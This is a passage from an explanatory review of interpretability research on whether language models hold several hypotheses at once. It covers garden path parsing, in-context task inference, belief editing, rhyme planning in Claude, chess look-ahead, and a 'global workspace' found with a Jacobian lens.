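Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two continuations, and Hanna and Mueller average the ratio over sentences. A complete account would score close to 1. For Pythia, the score was 0.20 on the "knew the song" sentences, so the selected features reproduced only a fifth of the effect. On the "signed the bill" sentences it was 3.48, so the selected features had a much larger effect than the whole model. For example, if the selected features push the difference 7 units towards "was" and features missing from the list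 push it 5 units back towards the comma, the whole model moves it by only 2 units, and the ratio is 3.5. Hanna and Mueller suspect that they missed many features that favour the first reading. For Gemma, the scores were 0.07 and 0.23.

The interventions show that the labelled features can change the prediction, and this holds even if the score is low or excessive. But with such a score, these features cannot be used to measure how much weight the model gives to each reading. For the "signed the bill" sentences, the missing features probably support one reading more than the other, so even comparing the two sides could be misleading.

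The interventions do not show whether the weaker reading contributes to the prediction either, because they strengthened one reading and removed the other at the same time. They also set features to 2.0, about five to seven times the average activations. A more direct test would remove only the weaker reading's features for each sentence and check whether that reading's continuation became less likely. Hanna and Mueller estimated the effect of removing each feature when selecting features, and found some that favoured each continuation, which is some evidence of this kind. However, these estimates were approximate, and many of the selected features were simple word detectors with no obvious connection to either reading.

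### What happens when the deciding word arrives

The vector at "bill" cannot change when "was" arrives, so any revision has to happen at "was" or later. Hanna and Mueller distinguish two ways the model could revise its reading. In repair, it selects among the features it has already computed for each reading. In reanalysis, it works out the structure again without using those features, starting from neutral information such as which words occurred and their parts of speech.

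They tested this with questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, the model had to answer "Did the boy smile?" (yes) or "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no). Pythia often gave the same answer to every question and scored 50%. Gemma answered 83.3% correctly for "knew the song" sentences and 70.9% for "signed the bill" sentences.

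The features behind Gemma's answers had almost nothing in common with those behind its earlier predictions. The two sets shared 0% of their combined features for the "knew the song" type and 0.2% for the "signed the bill" type. Changing the earlier subject and object detectors had little effect on accuracy. Removing the ten features that most favoured the first reading of the "signed the bill" sentences raised accuracy on that type only from 70.9% to 72.9%, or one more correct answer out of 48.

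Gemma therefore did not repair its earlier parse when it answered, but it did not seem to build a new one either. The most influential features were unrelated to sentence structure. Many favoured "Yes" or "No", and some of those for "Yes" responded to phrases such as "Certainly" or "Of course". Hanna and Mueller consider this closer to reanalysis than to repair, but different from human reanalysis, which is thought to involve building a new parse. They acknowledge that their method may have missed a reanalysis mechanism in the model. The experiment examined how the model answers a later question, so it reveals little about how "was" changes the weights of the two readings.

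An earlier study, *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (2024), examined misreadings in GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa. Other researchers have cited it as evidence that models' representations sometimes encode reanalysis, but Hanna and Mueller point out that the study did not use causal methods, so it cannot show that the models relied on a revised parse.

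Larger models also make mistakes that fit the first reading. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and models sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" They counted "no" as correct, although the sentence doesn't strictly rule out "yes". People saw one word at a time and answered only 37% of such questions correctly, compared with about 95% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%, even though it received the whole sentence and the question at once.

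Many of these errors have a cause other than the garden path. People also tended to answer "yes" when the sentence was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", presumably because men who hunt often hunt deer. To separate the two causes, Amouyal and colleagues compared both word orders. Models, like people, generally did worse with the garden path order, and the gap was larger with verbs such as "washed", which make sense without an object. When models had to split a sentence into two simpler ones, almost all were over 90% accurate with the other order but did worse with the garden path order.

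The first reading therefore seems to influence what models do even after the sentence has ruled it out. This could be consistent with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma barely used its earlier syntactic features to answer questions, because the first reading could affect the answer in other ways, for example through a general association between the man, hunting and the deer. Amouyal and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results do not show how the first reading affected the answers.

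### How large should the update be?

For garden path sentences, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose a way to measure the size of a revision. They compare the probabilities of all possible parses just before and just after a word. If $q$ is the earlier distribution and $p$ the later one, the size of the change is

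$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

where $y$ runs over the parses, and a higher $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on the most likely ones. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

In the earlier example, "was" moved the two readings from (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.04, 0.96), a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.9 bits. The surprisal of "was" was 5.6 bits, and the other 2.7 come from how unpredictable the word still is once the reader has updated the parse. So a rare word can be very surprising without changing the parse, which may be why surprisal is a poor guide to difficulty in garden path sentences.

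Zhou and colleagues calculated these changes with a parser they had trained, and compared them with the same reading times that Timkey and colleagues used. People slow down least in "knew the song" sentences, more in "signed the bill" sentences and most in "brought the mail" sentences. The belief change reproduced this order, but surprisal from a language model did not. The belief change also predicted larger slowdowns at higher values of $\alpha$, though still smaller than the real ones. Within a single sentence type, it was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences people would find harder.

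This is evidence about people, and the parser works differently from most language models. It is built on RoBERTa, which has no causal mask, and it recomputes every word's vector each time a new word arrives. But researchers could apply the same measure to a language model if they could reliably read the weight of each parse from the model's activations. They could then compare the change at "was" with the change Bayes' rule requires. The probes used so far are probably too imprecise, since they give weight to readings that the grammar rules out.

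### Representing an ambiguity and recognizing it

A model can have features active for both readings of a sentence without encoding that the readings exclude each other or that the sentence is ambiguous. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing both readings from recognizing the ambiguity, and their evidence concerns only representation. Similarly, an induction head with two equally good matches mixes both continuations without marking them as incompatible. Recognition matters when the ambiguity is part of the message, as in a pun or a polite evasion.

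Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, in *Trick or Neat* (2025), tested whether models can identify ambiguity. They used examples with ambiguous words, sounds and grammar, and varied them by changing the word order or substituting synonyms. When asked directly, the models gave unreliable answers, but linear probes on their activations identified ambiguity with high accuracy, sometimes above 90%. The activations therefore contain information about ambiguity that the models do not reliably use in their answers.

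A probe can label a sentence as ambiguous without reading out its meanings. It could learn that words like "bank" are often ambiguous, and apply the label even when the model has kept only one meaning.

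## Do language models weigh rival explanations of their prompt?

A prompt made of examples can leave the whole task ambiguous, not just the parse of a few words as in a garden path sentence. The example "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two, and a second example, "3 → 6", rules out squaring and adding two. Language models can often continue such lists correctly without any change to their weights, and researchers call this in-context learning too. Here the hypotheses are explanations of the prompt, meaning the tasks or processes that could have produced it.

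### Recognizing a task or computing from the prompt

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, a model learns many tasks from its training text, and the examples in a prompt shift probability among them. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, write the idea as

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

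and describe it as an over-simplification. After "2 → 4" alone, a model that gave the three rules equal weight would continue "5 →" with 10, 25 or 7, each with a probability of 1/3.

On the rival view, models apply a simpler statistical procedure to the prompt, such as an induction head's tally, without a stock of learned explanations. The two views overlap because that tally can match an ideal observer's predictions. They differ on whether a model recognizes explanations it already knows and on how much of the evidence it uses.

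Depending on their training data, small transformers can learn to recognize which known process generated a sequence or to estimate the process from the sequence itself. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports experiments with two-layer models trained on a fixed set of Markov chains, each with its own table of transition probabilities between ten states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models learned to recognize which chain a sequence came from and use its stored table. With more, they first learned to estimate the table from the sequence with an induction head, and could later switch to recognition if training continued. The researchers estimate that this switch never happens above roughly 7,000 chains. Recognition can predict well from a shorter sequence, but the model has to store every chain in its weights.

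In the recognition circuit, the first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The last MLP predicts the next state from this average and the current state. The circuit doesn't search for matching tokens. It needs the first MLP to encode the two states in each pair jointly, because if they were encoded separately, the sequences ABAB and AABB would have the same average. When the researchers replaced one chain's average with another's, the model's predictions followed the second chain's table.

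### How attention can add up evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each observation, which is the same as adding the ratios' logarithms to the log odds. This suits attention, which adds vectors. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, each head multiplies the odds that it is biased by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The OV circuit could copy the natural logarithms of these ratios, 0.470 and −0.916, from the positions of the flips.

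But attention weights sum to one. If an attention head gives every flip the same weight, it returns the mean of the evidence instead of the sum, and so loses the number of flips:

| | 3 heads, 1 tails | 6 heads, 2 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log evidence | 0.494 | 0.987 |
| Odds of the biased coin | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| Probability of the biased coin | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Mean log evidence | 0.123 | 0.123 |

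A fixed token at the start of the sequence can restore the count. If it gets the same attention score as each flip and contributes no evidence, the output is 0.494/5 = 0.099 after four flips and 0.987/9 = 0.110 after eight. The fixed token's weight is 1/5 after four flips and 1/9 after eight. The attention head can write this weight into a separate direction, and an MLP can divide the averaged evidence by it to recover 0.494 and 0.987.

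If the first token's score is much higher, the model doesn't need the division. Suppose the first token gets 1,000 times the weight of any single flip. Each flip then gets about a thousandth of the attention whether there are four flips or eight, so going from four to eight almost doubles the copied evidence, as it should. A later layer only has to amplify it. An attention head could keep count this way, but a trained model may do it differently, for example by using position information.

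The models trained on Mess3 had less need for a count, because older tokens carried less weight as evidence and the total weight of past tokens soon stopped growing. A coin's bias, by contrast, never changes, so every flip keeps its full weight.

### Task vectors as weights on hypotheses

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) ran a version of the coin experiment with dice. They trained six-layer transformers on sequences of rolls. Each sequence came from one of three dice with different face probabilities. For each die, they computed a task vector, which is the average activation on that die's sequences minus the average over all dice.

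The activation at each position was close to a weighted mix of the three task vectors, plus a component for the latest roll. On average, the weights closely followed the exact Bayesian probabilities of the three dice as rolls accumulated. If the match also holds for individual sequences, the models must keep the count in some form. Yan and colleagues didn't look for the attention heads responsible.

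To test whether the weights matter, researchers replaced them with randomly chosen ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the mixture implied by the new weights was 0.03, compared with 0.11 without the edit. In models trained on Markov chains, the divergence was 0.06, compared with 0.23. Assigning the task vectors to the wrong chains gave a divergence of 0.14 to 0.20, so it matters which vector stands for which hypothesis.

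The same study suggests that recognition and computing from the prompt can coexist in one model. Yan and colleagues trained models on three common dice and a varying number of rare ones. With enough rare dice, the models could also predict dice they had never seen, using directions almost perpendicular to the common dice's task vectors. Removing the task-vector directions more than erased the models' improvement from context on the common dice, but reduced the improvement on unfamiliar dice by only 12%. Removing the other directions reduced the improvement by 4% on the common dice and 96% on unfamiliar dice.

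The evidence from pretrained models is so far observational. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They had no exact posterior to compare this with, and they did not intervene on the weights.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set of tasks, the input was a country, and the answer was its capital, its continent or its name in uppercase. In another, the model had to add two numbers and write the sum in digits or in English, French or Spanish words.

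The models gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks in every set. On one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. These figures come from a single prompt, so the spread, at least in the output, is not a result of averaging over prompts. The model did not weigh the tasks equally, even though each had the same number of examples. Some tasks, such as giving the last letter of a word, received almost no probability.

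Xiong and colleagues call this "task superposition." To test whether it requires training on mixed prompts, they trained an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model to retrieve one of eight characters from a string. Within each training prompt, every example used the same character position. When a prompt mixed examples of two positions, the model's output probabilities still followed each position's share of the examples.

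This is hard to explain as Bayesian inference over the tasks the model had learned. If the tasks allow no errors, a mixed prompt is impossible under any of them. If they allow occasional errors, Bayes' rule should strongly favour whichever task has more examples. Suppose each example is 100 times as likely under the task it fits as under the other. With 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, the odds are $100^{12}/100^{8}$, or a hundred million to one, while an output that follows the proportions splits 60 to 40. An average over the examples would produce that split, because it keeps the proportions but not the total number of examples.

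Pretrained models are a less clear case because their training text probably includes lists that mix several patterns. An observer who expects such mixtures should predict a split close to 60 to 40.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for the mixture inside Llama-3 8B. They extracted task vectors from prompts with one task and from prompts that mixed several. With two tasks, the vector for the mixed prompt lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks, at a point that depended on the proportions. When they patched weighted averages of two task vectors into the model on prompts without examples, it again gave probability to both answers, so mixing task vectors is enough to produce superposition. But it doesn't fully explain superposition, because the patches produced more irrelevant answers than real mixed prompts did, and the probabilities followed the proportions less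 closely.

Later work has tried to explain where the mixed vector comes from. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes each example as contributing a roughly additive direction to such a vector, with attention setting its weight, and presents this as a plausible mechanism for task superposition. If this mechanism is right, the QK circuit could shift the balance between tasks by giving less weight to ambiguous examples.

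The mixture also seems short-lived. Once the model has generated the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with only one task.

### Hidden Markov models in a prompt

Pretrained models can also predict the output of a hidden Markov model from a long sample of it. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, asked which algorithm they use. They tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 different processes, with up to 4,096 tokens of context. The prompt contained only the tokens, so the models had to work out both the rules of the process and its current state. The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of five kinds of algorithm:

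| Algorithm | How it predicts the next token |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Knows the true probabilities and updates its belief exactly |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of the process, then predicts from them |
| Spectral | Builds update matrices from the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples |
| Linear n-gram | Adds a separate contribution from each of the last $n$ tokens |
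| Non-linear n-gram | Learns a contribution for each combination of the last $n$ tokens |

With four possible tokens and $n = 4$, the linear version has 16 input features and the non-linear version has 256.

The language models' predictions generally approached the oracle's as the context grew, but no other algorithm's predictions matched theirs for every process and length. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, which did well on short sequences, whereas the language models improved gradually.

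They then probed the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. For a process with three hidden states, a linear probe limited to the nine main directions of the activations recovered the oracle's belief well in the first few layers and again in late ones. With 243 directions, the probe was almost perfect from layer 1 onwards. But a probe with that many directions could be computing the belief from traces of recent tokens, so its success in early layers is weak evidence that the model has computed the belief by then.

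To test whether the model uses the belief, Dai and colleagues patched activations between sequences that implied different hidden states. They replaced the whole vector at the last position, its eight main directions, or only as much as needed to change the probe's reading. All three patches could move the prediction towards the one the new belief implies. But in a process with noisy tokens and rare state changes, even replacing the whole vector failed in layers 0 to 2, although the probe could already read the belief there. This may be because later layers collect the evidence again from earlier positions, which the patch leaves unchanged.

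In that process, good predictions require a long history. Patching the n-gram representation worked better than patching the spectral one, and patching a representation based only on the latest token had almost no effect. The model's predictions were also close to those of the linear n-gram method by position 64. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the right answer from a finite window of tokens instead of carrying an optimal belief forward.

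The patching comparison may favour the n-gram method, because its "belief" is a set of next-token scores, which are already close to the output. Belief updating is also more similar to the n-gram method than it looks. Piotrowski and colleagues found that small models add up fading corrections, and this sum is itself a linear n-gram method, since each token's contribution depends only on the token and its distance. At a fading rate of 0.55 per step, a token eight steps back has less than 1% of its original effect. When Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single process, its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens.

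One model, OLMo-2-1B, failed every patching test, although a probe could read the oracle's belief from its activations. Replacing the whole last-layer vector at the last position copies the other run's prediction. If the copied prediction does not match what the belief implies, the model probably does not use the belief to predict in ordinary runs, which is consistent with its poor performance on the task.

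### Editing a belief about a user

The most demanding intervention so far involves a task closer to ordinary use. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights to a user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights, then sees which the user preferred. Each preference has five possible strengths, so researchers can calculate the exact belief after every round.

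One version of Gemma-2 9B was fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's true choices. The first made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the chance level of one third. The order of the evidence made no significant difference to either fine-tuned version, as Bayes' rule requires. But both were more decisive than the assistant. The first gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with the assistant's 0.46.

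Linear probes could decode beliefs about the preferences from about layer 15 onwards, more accurately in the Bayesian version. When the researchers put that version's decoded beliefs into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight, the resulting choices matched the assistant's 86% of the time, barely more often than the model's own choices did. For the other version, the same procedure raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model seems to contain useful information that it doesn't use.

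To edit a belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples in which a given preference was especially strong or weak. They blended this average into the activations at the token that reports the user's fourth choice and at the tokens after it. A successful edit should change the recommendation when it would change the assistant's, and leave it alone otherwise. The table shows how often each happened for one preference when the edit fully replaced the original activations:

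| Tokens edited | Layers edited | Changed when it should | Stayed when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 94% |
| 4 | 8 | 28% | 98% |
| 32 | 1 | 60% | 89% |
| 32 | 8 | 96% | 77% |

Editing a single position in a single layer had no effect on behaviour. Extending the edit to more positions helped more than extending it to more layers, which suggests that the belief, or the evidence for it, is spread over many positions.

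In their main test, the researchers edited 32 tokens across layers 18–25 at half strength. The two success rates averaged 0.77 for the Bayesian version and 0.52 for the other. A model that never changes its recommendation would score 0.5. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the recommendations. The effect was weaker in a Llama model and close to chance in a Qwen model, so it may depend on the model family.

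In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation. Attention heads in lower layers may have already moved the needed information to the position where the model makes its recommendation, leaving the belief readable at the earlier positions but no longer used. The probes could also read the belief at the recommendation's position, but adding a steering vector there never worked better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores the belief at that position, because steering was also less effective than blending at the earlier positions.

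### Where are the hypotheses stored?

Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked different attention links in the Bayesian version of Gemma to test whether it keeps a running belief or counts again each round. A model that revised a running belief after each round would need only the latest version to make its next recommendation, while one that counted again would need access to all the earlier rounds. When each recommendation could attend only to the feedback just before it, agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When the final recommendation could attend to all the earlier flights and choices, but earlier recommendations could not build on one another, agreement fell only to 68%.

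The model therefore seems to rely more on collecting the evidence again than on passing a belief along. But both restrictions impaired the model, and it had not trained with either, so it may normally combine the two routes. The gap between the two restrictions was smaller in the Llama and Qwen models.

This fits what we would expect from the causal mask and the cache. The evidence for each hypothesis stays at the positions where it appeared, and the model computes the weights of the hypotheses only when a later position attends to that evidence. Where a patch at the last position works, as in Qwen-3-1.7B, it probably changes the combined result and leaves the evidence unchanged. A direct test would be to edit the belief at one position, add more evidence, and check the next prediction. If the model carries a running belief forward, the effect of the edit should persist, but if it recomputes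 the belief from the original examples, the effect should mostly disappear. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues continued the sequence in this way.

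## Do models prepare several possible continuations before choosing one?

In the previous sections, the model had to infer something already settled, such as the structure of a sentence or a user's preferences. When a model writes a poem or picks a chess move, the possibilities are its own future choices. No later evidence will show that "rabbit" was the right rhyme, so there may be nothing to update in the Bayesian sense. But a model could still hold several continuations, compare how well they fit, and use the comparison to choose what to do first.

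### Finding a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had two candidate rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, rather than finding a rhyme only at the end. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both word features.

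To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This edit at the line break made the model more likely to end the line with "green", but it had no effect at other positions.

The words in between stayed the same in this test, so the edit could reach the end of the line only through attention. Later positions must have read the vector at the line break, either directly or through a position that had already read it. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed in their attribution graphs, so the graphs do not explain why any head attended to the line break.

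The planned word also shaped the words before it. When the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features helped activate features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words that led towards "habit" instead. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, the injection changed "the peaceful night" to "the path of a lone white rabbit".

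Both candidates were active at the same position on a single prompt, so this case shows coexistence without any averaging. The evidence that the model uses them is stronger for "rabbit" than for "habit". The model switched to "habit" when the researchers removed "rabbit", which suggests that "habit" was available as a fallback. But the features for the rhyming sound were still active, and the model could have used them to find "habit" again. A cleaner test would be to remove only "habit" and check whether "rabbit" becomes more likely.

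The two candidates compete in the sense that the line can end with only one of them, but the researchers do not describe either as suppressing the other. The model could in principle return to a rejected candidate, because the causal mask keeps the vector at the line break unchanged while the model writes. The experiment shows that the model can switch to "habit" after an intervention, but not whether it would ever switch without one, for example after an unexpected word.

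The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their method missed some of the features.

### Planned words or associations?

A simpler explanation is that "rabbit" is active because the line mentions a carrot and ends with a similar sound, much as "doctor" might bring "nurse" to mind. This association could make "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line even if the model had not prepared for it. Several active candidates would then be related words rather than alternatives the model was considering.

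*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition of planning. A representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to write both the planned word and earlier words that make it fit. For example, a feature for "accountant" might cause a model to write "an" instead of "a". The paper reports that some models have such features and that removing them changes the output. On rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

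By this definition, "rabbit" was a plan in the carrot poem, because removing it changed the words that led up to the rhyme. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight". Replacing the representation of "fight" with that of "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which a simple association with "night" would not explain.

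The mechanism is probably not unique to Claude. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares this kind of implicit planning in several language models and reports circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these results mostly concern the word the model ends up using. To show that a model has planned for two endings, researchers would need to find that each ending influences the earlier words while both are active. One sign might be that the model prefers words that suit either ending.

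### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, researchers can calculate which continuations are good. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network is a transformer with 64 positions, one for each square of the board. The version researchers have studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network receives a single board and outputs a probability for every legal move. The full engine also runs an explicit search over future moves, but the studies below examine only the network, so any look-ahead must happen within one forward pass.

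Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used activation patching to test a chess network for look-ahead. They replaced some of its activations with those from an altered board to see which squares affected the choice of move. Some squares that would become important only later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the first move. They also found attention heads that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. Information can pass from a later move to an earlier one because all the squares belong to the same input.

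A simple probe trained to predict the best move two turns ahead was right 92% of the time on boards where the network had found a single best line. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

These experiments followed only one line of play at a time. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They also chose unusually complex boards, where look-ahead was more likely to be needed. They do not have a precise account of the network's algorithm.

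Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer and alternative sequences of moves. The network could process information about boards up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between boards. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several possible sequences rather than just one.

A chess network could store several lines of play separately, because they often involve different squares. Suppose a knight move prepares an attack on h7, while a rook move prepares one on e8. If the network keeps both lines, disrupting its activations at h7 should mainly lower the probability of the knight move, and disrupting those at e8 should mainly lower that of the rook move. If both effects appear in the same position, the two lines coexist and each affects the output. Showing only that a square in a second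 line influences the output is weaker evidence, because the network might represent a threat there without having computed the whole sequence.

The probabilities of all legal moves in the output sum to one, so one candidate move can gain probability only if others lose it. Researchers could follow the candidates from layer to layer on many boards to find out whether a move that the network has discounted can return in a later layer.

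*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The network may therefore choose a move because it resembles good moves from training, even if look-ahead has found a better continuation for another move.

### What is the workspace that researchers found in Claude?

The rhyme and chess experiments each test for particular candidates. Gurnee and colleagues looked more broadly for everything a language model is ready to put into words. They drew on global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. It holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for reasoning and report when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The workspace has limited capacity, so information competes to enter it. The researchers take no position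 on whether a model with a similar structure has any experiences.

To find such a structure, they developed the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text. The method measures how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

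$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can reproduce, and treat it as an approximation of the model's workspace.

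In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were active at a typical position in the middle layers. They never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens showed little that made sense in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mostly showed the next token.

The J-space is small, but the model relies on it for some kinds of reasoning. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represents "spider" without writing it. Replacing that representation with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

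### How many candidates fit?

A model can have 25 active directions without holding 25 hypotheses. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists from a single category, almost all 80 words appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the words that belong to it. The simpler explanation, that the active words are associations, is right in this case.

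Lists of unrelated words give a better idea of how many words the model can hold at one position. At each comma, the lens showed about six of the words read so far across all layers, but only one or two in any single layer. The total did not grow as the list continued. The model can therefore hold more words by keeping different ones in different layers.

The contents also displace one another. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared from the lens after a single colour. They had stayed there while the list contained only animals, so the new category, and not merely the passing of time, displaced them.

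In another experiment, the model was told to concentrate on two things while copying a sentence. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, a position that held one also held the other 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they were independent. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and calculate $3^2 - 2$, the fruits and the answer shared a position only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. The calculation seems to keep other content out of the positions it occupies.

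Neither experiment involves rival hypotheses, because a model can think about both lemons and cows without contradiction. The lens lists active words but not the relations between them, so "lemon or cow" and "lemon and cow" could look the same. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats the workspace as a loose collection of concepts and may miss further structure.

### Do rival interpretations share the workspace?

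The closest test of rival interpretations used artificially ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap with a blend of the vectors for two countries:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A) for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay between the activations for pure B and pure A.

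In the early layers, this measure changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other as $\alpha$ passed a threshold. Neuroscientists who favour the workspace theory describe a similar all-or-nothing transition in the brain, which they call ignition.

An average over trials can fall halfway between two countries even when each trial is close to one of them, so the researchers also examined individual trials at the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, most trials had activations near the halfway point. By the middle of the network, the J-space part of the activation was usually close to one country, while the rest was often still in between. In later layers, both parts had settled.

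The blend therefore meets the test of coexistence in the early layers but not in the later ones, where the model has committed to one country. It is unclear how much this reveals about ordinary ambiguity. No real text produces a vector halfway between two countries, so the network may be treating the blend as a damaged version of one word and repairing it. Keeping both countries also serves no purpose in this sentence, whereas keeping two options would be useful for an ambiguous sentence or a line with two good rhymes.

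The model also seemed to settle on one option when choosing a strategy. The prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, told the model that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Both strategies were in the prompt, but only the one that suited the outcome (repeating after a happy one, switching after a sad one) was strongly present in the lens. Swapping the two strategies in the J-space reversed the model's choice in both directions, which is good evidence that the model uses the selected strategy. However, the outcome clearly favoured one strategy, so there was little reason to keep the other.

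The evidence from a counting task was less clear. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These could be rival estimates, or the directions for similar numbers could overlap. Editing the representation of one of the neighbouring numbers and checking whether the answer shifts would help distinguish these explanations.

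### Can a candidate return after it leaves the workspace?

The model may still represent a word that has disappeared from the lens. In another version of the counting task, the model had to continue a passage with lines of about the same width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length directly, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

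Information outside the J-space can therefore influence the output, and it can enter the J-space when a task requires a report. A rejected candidate might return to the J-space in the same way, since attention can still read it from earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this means the workspace doesn't have to keep everything active. But they did not test whether a displaced animal name, or the losing country in a blend, returns when later words favour it.

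The researchers did find attention heads that could carry such content between positions. These "broadcast heads" strongly amplify J-space directions and copy them without mixing them up. In one experiment, they injected a concept while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it had noticed an unusual thought. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, disabling the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. What determines which contents enter the workspace remains unknown.

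### How researchers responded to the workspace claim

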